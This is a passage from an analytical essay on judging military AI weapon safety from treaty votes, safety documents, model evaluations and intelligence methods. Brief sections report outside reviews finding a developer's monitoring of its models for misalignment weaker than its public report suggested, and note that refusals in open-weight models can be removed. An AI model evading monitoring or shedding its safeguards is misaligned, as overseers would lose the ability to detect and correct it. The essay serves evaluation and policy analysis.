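| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 (167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining) | Against | Not against | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 (118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining) | Against | Not against | Against |
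| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not join |

The resolution on autonomous weapons encouraged more discussion and asked governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, so a vote for it did not limit any weapon. The votes are also a poor guide to how a country handles its weapons. Poland, China and Iran all abstained, but this does not show that they test their weapons in the same way.

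A vote also doesn't reliably show what a government wants from a treaty. India voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), but neither opposed a similar one in 2025 nor abstained. In September 2026 Lex International, a group that funds work on such issues, still counted India among the "key opponents of negotiations," according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China abstained on the 2025 resolution in December, a month after its State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), with a chapter called "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields."

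### The November 2026 review conference

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On September 4, 2026, the treaty's group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature," according to a United Nations transcript. The United States, Russia and China therefore accepted the text without committing to a treaty.

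The members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented one. On November 21, the conference ended and gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The members will decide later whether it should be binding.

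According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a draft from about 2 a.m. on the last night would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, wants a treaty and was describing a closed meeting, so these details are less certain than the result. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, gives the same result and also says that Russian opposition weakened it.

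None of these three accounts blames China, but that is only weak evidence that China wanted a treaty. A government that expects others to block a proposal can stay quiet and avoid the blame.

### China's five conditions

China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature." Its foreign ministry explained in October 2025 that states should first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. Under the CCW's consensus rule, China could block that agreement itself and then say conditions were not yet mature.

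China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, to be prohibited, and "acceptable" ones, to be regulated. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons and suggests banning weapons that have all five. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a good test case for the proposed ban. According to the Ukrainian account, people sent the drone to a gas station, where its software was to pick out a propane tank by itself.

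| China's condition | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal payload | Yes. The explosion killed three people. |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Arguable. Nobody could steer it after launch, but people had chosen the gas station. |
| No way to terminate the operation once it has started | Probably. It had no antenna through which anyone could call it off. |
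| Indiscriminate killing, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Probably not. The software looked for particular kinds of object. |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Nothing suggests so. Its developers could have trained it to recognize tanks before the flight. |

The drone therefore falls outside the ban, even if it meets the first three conditions. It would still be autonomous in the ordinary sense, because its software chose the target after launch.

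The fourth condition is also narrower than the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack can be indiscriminate because nobody has directed it at a specific military objective. Software that targets only fuel tanks, but cannot tell an army's fuel depot from a civilian gas station, could cause such attacks. China's wording would not cover it, because the software would not be killing "regardless of" its targets.

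If a ban covers only weapons that meet all of its conditions, it can cover no more weapons than meet the rarest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 models of lethal autonomous weapon, of which 40 cannot be called off after launch and two keep learning in combat. A ban on weapons that cannot be called off would cover 40 models, but China's, which also requires that the weapon keep learning, would cover two at most. A developer could also avoid China's ban by freezing the software before launch, which most armies would want anyway so that the weapon behaved as it had in tests.

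The drone does not fit China's "acceptable" category either. Acceptable weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time," which is impossible without a link. The paper therefore leaves a gap between the weapons it would ban and those it calls acceptable. It describes weapons with all five characteristics as clearly dangerous without claiming that a weapon with four is safe, and it invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But it suggests banning only weapons with all five.

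The same five conditions appeared in an earlier Chinese position paper. Lawfare criticized them, arguing that a ban based on them could be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing other autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that China kept the requirement to meet all five through the 2025 talks. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, repeats general principles such as "AI for good" but contains no new definition.

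China also told campaigners in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Under that position, a state could stockpile even the weapons that met all five conditions.

A government planning to build thousands of drones that select their own targets could accept the ban China proposes as easily as a government planning to build none. China's support for the ban is therefore almost no evidence of which drones the PLA is building, though it is better evidence of which weapons Beijing wants to remain free to build.

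### Russia's case for existing law

Russia holds that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, already governs autonomous weapons. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes a 2022 Russian paper on how international law applies to these weapons. JURIST reports that at the 2026 conference Russia also cited a 2024 paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

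Russia has given other reasons over the years. In a paper for the experts' talks, Russia (2018) warned that a definition of autonomous weapons should not hold back peaceful research on robotics and AI, or sort weapons into categories that suit the politics of one group of states. Russian diplomats have also argued that automation can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate.

Some of this is reasonable. The rule against attacking civilians applies to a drone's users whatever software it runs, and accurate software could hit fewer bystanders than a tired pilot would. But most governments at the conference thought the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Those rules require commanders to take feasible precautions, but they don't specify how long a drone may search by itself or over how large an area. A new treaty could set those limits, and investigators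 could then check a drone's settings against them.

Russia's 2018 paper says that existing weapons with a high degree of automation should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. If Russia applied that reasoning to each new weapon once it was in service, a treaty would cover only weapons not yet in service. The paper does not show that Russia would do this.

Even if existing law is sufficient, as Russia claims, that would not show that Russia obeys it. Enforcement depends mostly on each state's own weapon reviews, and the Lieber Institute notes that China and other major powers disclose little about theirs.

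### "They signed, so they are careful"

This inference holds only if the text demands careful behavior, the text covers the weapon in question, and the government does what it promised.

The Political Declaration partly satisfies the first premise because it calls for rigorous testing, but it sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of trials. A state could therefore say it had tested a drone after ten flights or after 10,000.

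Pledges of human control often don't cover the weapon in question. The Lima statement concerns nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence about drones, and China's proposed ban would not cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine signed the A Coruña text, and its former defense minister has said that its forces were testing drones that select their own targets. Such tests don't violate the text, which affirms human responsibility for AI weapons but does not ban autonomous ones.

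Signatures don't help establish the third premise, which concerns whether the signatory keeps its promise, and they could be misleading. China endorsed the text in The Hague but not the one in Seoul 19 months later. This change is much more likely to reflect a more demanding second text, or a shift in China's diplomatic calculations, than a decline in the PLA's testing.

### "They refused, so they are reckless"

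This inference holds only if a careful government has no other reason to refuse, and if a government that refuses is rejecting human control rather than something else in the text. American refusals are a good check on both premises.

The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden between the two votes, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive was in force for both. The second vote therefore did not mean that the Pentagon had abandoned the directive's rules on testing and review.

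The vote on AI in nuclear command is an even clearer example. The resolution called for human control over nuclear command systems, which is close to what Biden had affirmed with Xi a year earlier. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Britain and France had also publicly committed to human control over nuclear decisions, so they can hardly have been rejecting the principle. They may have objected to other parts of the text, such as its reference to the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons.

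None of this shows that the United States is careful. A new administration could loosen testing without changing the directive, and no one could tell from its UN votes either.

The same reasoning applies to Russia's refusals to accept a binding treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of careless military powers and 70 percent of careful ones would refuse one. An analyst who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that Russia was careless should raise that to only about 56 percent after a refusal. Wreckage from a drone that nobody could call off is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

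Russia's reported objection to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" is somewhat more informative than its votes, because the draft had already left open whether the instrument would be binding, and Russia could have vetoed the result. If Løvold's account is right, Russia was unwilling even to discuss limits on those terms. That suggests it wants to avoid limits on future weapons, but it doesn't show how thoroughly Russia tests the weapons it has.

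## Published safety documents and what they leave out

Outsiders can do little with a promise to test a weapon, but they can compare published test results with wreckage, accidents and the weapon's record in combat. Test results are one kind of safety documentation, which also includes standards, reviews and risk reports. For a drone that selects its own targets, good documentation would include:

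1. A weapon review, the state's legal check on whether its forces can use a new weapon lawfully. To judge this drone, the lawyers would have to know how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one.
2. Test standards and results. The standards set what testers measure and what score counts as a pass. The results give one version's scores, including its failures.
3. Rules for operators, such as how large an area the drone may search, for how long, and how to stop it.
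4. Incident reports that explain what went wrong and what the military changed afterwards.
5. Independent checks by people who don't benefit if the drone passes.

No government is known to have published all of this for any AI weapon, partly because some of it would help an enemy.

### No documents, no testing and bad testing

Finding no published safety documents does not show that a military does no safety testing, or that its testing is bad. An analyst would need separate evidence for each conclusion.

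| Finding | What would support it |
|---|---|
| No documents: the state has published nothing about the system's safety | A thorough search, in the right languages, of the places where such documents would appear |
| No safety practice: nobody tests or reviews the system | Insiders' testimony, or internal records showing that units received it untested |
| Poor safety practice: people test and review it, but badly | Faked or failed tests that nobody acted on, repeated accidents of the same kind, or a dangerous design fault in recovered hardware |

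Careful and careless militaries both usually keep their test results secret, so a lack of published results is only weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of careful militaries and 98 percent of careless ones keep their results secret. An analyst who initially put the chance of carelessness at 50 percent should raise it to only about 52 percent after finding no published results.

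### What China and Russia publish

China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires them to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It does not require them to publish the review or disclose that it took place. The Lieber Institute's finding that China and other major powers disclose little about their reviews is therefore not evidence that they have broken the rule.

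More is public about Chinese testing. China's national military standards carry the prefix GJB, and outsiders know the titles and some of the texts. GJB 5000B, for example, covers how developers of military software should manage requirements, tests and changes. A company that follows it will probably keep better records, but the standard does not set an acceptable error rate for recognizing tanks. A certificate is also only as reliable as the assessor and the paperwork, and the PLA's ban on Shanxi 100 Trust shows that bidders sometimes submit false documents.

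New PLA regulations on testing equipment took effect in February 2022. According to state media, they require performance tests, then trials under combat-like conditions, and further assessment once units have the equipment. The regulations are good evidence that the PLA has a testing system, but not that a particular drone went through it or that the trials were hard enough.

Chinese military writing on reliability is more candid. The experts in Bresnick's study complained about the testing of military AI, and PLA Daily has since printed similar warnings. Complaints about testing imply that some testing takes place, so it is probably false that the PLA as a whole has no safety practice. The complaints give some support to the claim that its safety practice is poor, at least for 2020 to 2022, but they are about the field in general and do not show that a particular system, such as CETC's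 Atlas swarm, is unsafe.

Russia publishes less, and many of its military standards, which carry the prefix GOST RV, are restricted. It has told other governments that in 2022 its Defense Ministry approved a concept for developing and using AI weapons. This suggests that officials have written down some principles, but outsiders still can't see what a drone must do to pass testing.

Analysts can learn more about safety practice from wreckage than from published documents. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, Russia was testing experimental targeting software over a city, on a drone that nobody could call off. That would be evidence of poor safety practice in that program, whatever Russia's standards require. It would not apply to every Russian AI weapon, since some keep a radio link to a pilot. Ukraine's tests in Crimea raise the same questions about whether an operator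 can stop the drones and who is nearby when they fail.

Neither country is known to publish regular reports on accidents with its AI weapons. Officials may have to comment when an accident happens in public. After a Russian Su-34 dropped a bomb on the Russian city of Belgorod in April 2023, the Defense Ministry acknowledged an accidental release and announced an investigation. But governments can also publish a false explanation, as Soviet officials did after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

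### What the United States publishes and withholds

The Pentagon's public 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must give operators controls that a trained person can readily understand, and the military must train those operators. An American journalist or member of Congress can therefore ask whether a particular weapon met a specific requirement. China and Russia are not known to have published anything comparably specific.

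The Pentagon seldom publishes its legal reviews or its approvals of individual weapons, and it keeps many test scores secret. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so it is not bound by Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

Independent checks are the clearest difference. The Pentagon's operational test office reports to Congress each year and publishes a version of the report, and the Government Accountability Office publishes audits of weapons programs. These checks can weaken, as when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office's staff by about half in May 2025.

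American incident reports have sometimes been frank. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported in a published summary that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Outsiders know about this poor safety practice only because an American panel investigated and published its findings, so a country that withheld such a report would look safer.

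The Pentagon has so far withheld its findings on a much deadlier strike, which killed about 120 children at a girls' school in Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays reporting by CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

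In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigators had nearly finished months earlier and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) summarizes that account. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) appeared on the same day as Bloomberg's story, so it is probably not a second source. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26.

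American forces were using the Maven AI system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike on the school to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The investigators may know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old its data was and how long anyone spent checking. Until the Pentagon publishes their findings, outsiders can't show that AI caused the deaths or rule out that it played a part.

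The delay is weak evidence about the software, because an administration might hold back a report on dead schoolchildren before an election whether investigators blamed an algorithm, an old map or a general. The investigation does show that someone examined the strike. Even full compliance with Directive 3000.09 would not have settled the matter, because the directive governs weapons and Maven is a decision support system.

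### Civilian documents don't fill the gap

Chinese institutions publish a good deal about the safety of civilian AI, but few of these texts deal with how an army tests its own weapons. They are therefore a poor substitute for the missing military documents.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, is the broadest of these documents. It covers hazards from biased data to loss of control over AI and gives advice to developers, service providers and users. It discusses weapons as a misuse risk, since AI might help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles. The framework contains no test standard for the PLA's drones or command software.

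China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A military unit that runs DeepSeek on an internal network offers no such service, so a company's compliance with the measures is not evidence about the unit's system.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. In a companion report, researchers tested models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, manipulating people, deceiving their developers and copying themselves. Some of these tests matter to armies, especially the cyber tests, but the researchers did not test whether a model could guide a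 drone or how often it would rank the wrong building as a target.

Russia's 2021 code of ethics for AI explicitly covers only systems for civilian purposes. Such limits are normal and aren't by themselves a sign of bad faith. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Chinese companies' safety reports vary widely. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with a 2025 paper in the journal *Nature*, and most of the tests covered harmful answers to users. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking for its GLM-5.2 model, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

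CAISI's own tests later showed why an analyst should keep the three findings apart. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, so Z.ai had very probably worked on safety without publishing the results. But the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building software to exploit security holes, so its safeguards were also poor in at least one respect. An analyst could not have inferred either fact from the lack of published results.

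### Open publication still needs checking

If the PLA began publishing long risk reports on its AI systems, outsiders would still need someone to check what the reports left out. Anthropic's reports show the difference such a check can make. The company publishes risk reports on its Claude models and keeps fuller versions for internal use. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read some of the unpublished material.

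*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

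Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers learned of the weakness because Anthropic had described it candidly in the internal report. An army that also lied in its internal reports would be much harder to catch this way.

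Another example is Anthropic's public report in August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded that figure. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

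METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its reviewers found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions were important, which is more than most military auditors can do, but the public cannot check the redacted evidence and has to trust METR's judgment.

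A weak document doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, either. METR read non-public material about an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR was judging the argument, and the claim may still be true. These reviews cover one company that chose to let reviewers in, so they can't show how often public safety reports present their publishers too favorably. But they are a reason to treat an unchecked military report, Chinese or American, as the publisher's own account.

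### When outsiders can run the tests themselves

Most of these limits do not apply to open-weight models, because outsiders can test them even if the developer publishes no safety documents. PLA purchase notices name several of these models, so the test results are somewhat relevant to what the PLA could use.

Outside tests can show when a developer has overstated a model's ability. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics tests. But on a private programming test, whose questions could not have leaked into the training data, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months old when GLM-5.2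 came out.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did better in joint tests by CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of building software exploits, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20 of them. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

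K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This proves K3 can do it, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no active defenders, which a military target presumably would have. Small gaps between models also mean little because the same model's score can vary between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on the exploit test here but 21.4 percent on the same test in CAISI's report earlier that month.

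CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to win. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," in a release from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Readers can disregard his statement and still use the scores, because a Chinese laboratory can download the same models and publish a rebuttal if the scores are wrong.

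### Could Kimi K3 write software for a drone?

The tests most closely related to weapons are in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Researchers asked K3 and several Claude models to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. K3 wrote a program to fly the drone rather than flying it directly, then corrected the program using the results of a simulated flight and tried again.

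In the main test, each launch began about 100 meters above the ground and 300 to 450 meters from a vehicle. The researchers marked the vehicle with a box in the first camera frame, and the program had to follow and hit it within 90 seconds without GPS, a task called terminal guidance. Each model had five sessions of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches.

In a separate test, the program had to find a target somewhere ahead and drop dummy payloads on it. A flight succeeded if the median miss was five meters or less, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade.

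| Simulated task | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly colored vehicle | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 1.6% | 0% | 47% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 1.6% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Drop payloads near a stationary bullseye | 83% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Drop payloads near a target moving at 3 meters per second | 53% | Under half | 76% |

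K3 hit the target in about nine of 540 launches, an overall rate of 1.6 percent, and nearly all of those hits were on the parked vehicle. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. In a third test, K3's programs navigated well with a clean GPS signal, but when the researchers jammed or faked the signal, the drone ended up more than 100 meters from its destination. A drone programmed by K3 alone would have performed poorly in Ukraine, where jamming is routine.

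Anthropic also tested tasks that come before an attack, such as finding where a photograph was taken. K3 placed about one photo in six within a kilometer of the correct location, but its median error was 385 kilometers. The company notes that the test is more like finding people in cities than locating a unit on a battlefield.

Anthropic treats its drone results as a lower bound on what the models can do. The models had no internet access and no human partner, and the worst failures were in tracking the target, which some real drones leave to a separate module. But the simulated camera images were much simpler than footage of a real road, and code that works in a simulator may fail on hardware. The percentages are also less certain than they would be with 540 independent launches, because the launches in each session all used versions of the same program.

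Anthropic competes with Moonshot and argues in the same article for limiting China's access to advanced chips. It therefore has reasons to present Chinese models as dangerous and its own as better. The most awkward result for Anthropic is that its own Opus 5 was by far the best at writing the strike software. Another laboratory could check K3's low scores by testing it on a similar simulator.

### Why a public model doesn't describe a military one

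A PLA unit that downloaded K3 could train it further on the unit's own flight records and pictures of American vehicles, which might make it much better at drone software than the version Anthropic tested. The unit could also connect the model to maps, sensor feeds and a library of working guidance code, or shrink it to fit a smaller computer, which usually makes it less accurate. After such changes, the public scores could understate or overstate the model's ability, and nobody outside the unit would know which.

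Results about safeguards apply even less to military versions. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, and that known methods can remove its refusals. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed. Because an army could remove the refusals and would want to, a high refusal rate in the public version is almost no evidence that a military version would refuse.

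Safety also means something different for a weapon than for a chatbot. A chatbot developer may count a refusal to discuss explosives as a success, but a commander needs to know how often the software confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier and whether it stops when told to. Neither CAISI nor Anthropic measured these things for any Chinese military system. Many Russian drones recognize objects using small onboard programs such as YOLO, which are a different kind of software from K3.

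The results also go out of date quickly. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. By April 2026, CAISI considered DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and K3 beat it on the cyber tests in July.

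Public tests can still support a limited claim about capability. Once a model's weights are online, any military with suitable servers can get at least the capability the testers measured, if it runs the model as competently as they did. For K3, that includes software that drops a payload close to a stationary target in a simulator. Only evidence from inside the PLA could show whether any unit has used K3 for this, and how carefully the unit tested the result.

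## How intelligence agencies reach judgments under uncertainty

Intelligence agencies can sometimes get evidence from inside a foreign military. They intercept messages, recruit informants, direct satellites and take apart captured weapons. They also read much of what outside researchers read. RAND (2026), for example, compiled more than 100 articles on the PLA's use of AI from 16 PLA-affiliated journals that government analysts can also read. If RAND and an agency reach the same conclusion from the same articles, their agreement adds little evidence that the conclusion is correct.

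### What secret collection can add

An agency that breaks into a developer's network may be able to copy the source code, the best evidence of what one version of the software was written to do. But militaries keep much of their sensitive software on networks with no outside connection. Radio intercepts become less useful as weapons become more autonomous, because a drone that needs no pilot may transmit nothing. Intercepted conversations, like official speeches, can contain exaggeration, since an officer who exaggerates to his superiors in writing will probably do so by phone too.

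Human sources can reveal things that wrecked equipment would not, such as who ordered a program and how its tests went. But most people know only their own part of a project. A battalion commander who sees a ranked list of targets on a screen may not know whether a neural network or a simple table of priorities produced it. Informants may also exaggerate to keep their pay, or secretly work for the other side.

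Analysts can use satellite images to count launch vehicles, watch test ranges and roughly estimate a data center's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. But the images don't show whether the data center's servers are training a translation model or a targeting model.

An agency may also have better tools than Ukrainian engineers for reading an encrypted drive from a captured drone, and it can quietly buy Chinese drones from third countries. But it learns only about the version it examines, which may be an export model.

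These methods work best together. Suppose satellites photograph new command vehicles at ten brigades, an informant reports that the vehicles carry targeting software, and intercepted messages show crews asking for help when the software crashes. This would be strong evidence that the army has fielded the software, but not of how often it picks the wrong target.

### Probability and confidence

In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

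American analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive ties seven terms to ranges of probability, and British agencies have a similar yardstick:

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
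| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, so a probability of 50 percent has no term. The two scales can also make the same judgment sound different. If analysts in both countries think there is a 42 percent chance that a Chinese drone selects its own targets, the Americans should call it "unlikely" and the British "a realistic possibility." Most readers would find the British version more worrying. The American bands are wide, since "likely" covers odds from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1.

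The directive treats analytic confidence separately. Confidence is a rating of the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. Agencies usually rate it low, moderate or high.

An agency might judge it likely that a particular brigade uses AI software to choose targets, but have low confidence in that judgment because its only source is one officer who says so. If the officer turned out to be lying, the probability might fall from 70 percent to 20. If the agency instead had complete and reliable delivery records showing that exactly half of all brigades received the software and use it, but not which ones, it would judge with high confidence that there is a roughly even chance that this brigade uses it. More copies of the same records would leave the probability at 50 percent.

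A minister who receives the "likely, with low confidence" judgment might ask for more intelligence before acting, though low confidence does not mean the judgment is probably false. If the judgment is "roughly even chance, with high confidence", the minister should plan for both possibilities, because more of the same evidence won't help.

To prevent such confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst should instead write, for example, "It is likely that this brigade uses AI software to choose targets. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." Public statements don't always follow this rule. In January 2025 the CIA said in a single sentence that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one.

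The directive also requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, including whether someone may be deceiving them. They have to separate what they know from what they assume, and they should say what new evidence would change their minds. They must not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. These rules govern method, so an agency can follow all of them and still reach a false conclusion.

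### Comparing three hypotheses

Directive 203 also requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives. A well-known way to do this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. The method is meant to keep analysts from collecting facts that fit their favorite explanation without noticing that the same facts fit the others.

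Consider whether ordinary PLA units use AI decision support for targeting. There are three hypotheses:

- **Fielded:** ordinary units have working software and use it regularly.
- **Prototypes only:** the software works in laboratories, exercises or a few trial units.
- **Mostly announcement:** little exists beyond displays and plans.

The table gives the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if each hypothesis were true. All the percentages are invented, and so is the last piece of evidence, which is of a kind only an intelligence agency could obtain.

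| Evidence | Fielded | Prototypes only | Mostly announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China unveils an AI system for planning air strikes | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| PLA buyers request AI targeting tools | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| PLA-linked developers publish a paper on an AI aide for battalion commanders | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Foreign military operators conclude that the PLA could struggle with unplanned targets | 40% | 70% | 70% |
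| An agency intercepts complaints about faults in targeting software from several ordinary brigades (imagined) | 40% | 2% | 1% |

The unveiling of the air strike system is nearly useless here because China would be about as likely to stage it in all three cases. The purchase requests and the paper count against "mostly announcement," but they don't help separate fielded software from prototypes. Much of the research that makes headlines doesn't help with that either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defense, which they could do whether or not any brigade received the results.

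Among the four real pieces of evidence, only the operators' view of the PLA, which Jones and colleagues collected, separates "fielded" from "prototypes only." If the analyst starts with the three hypotheses equally probable and multiplies down each column, the four pieces give these results:

- Fielded: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.202, or 33 percent of the total
- Prototypes only: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.353, or 57 percent
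- Mostly announcement: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.063, or 10 percent

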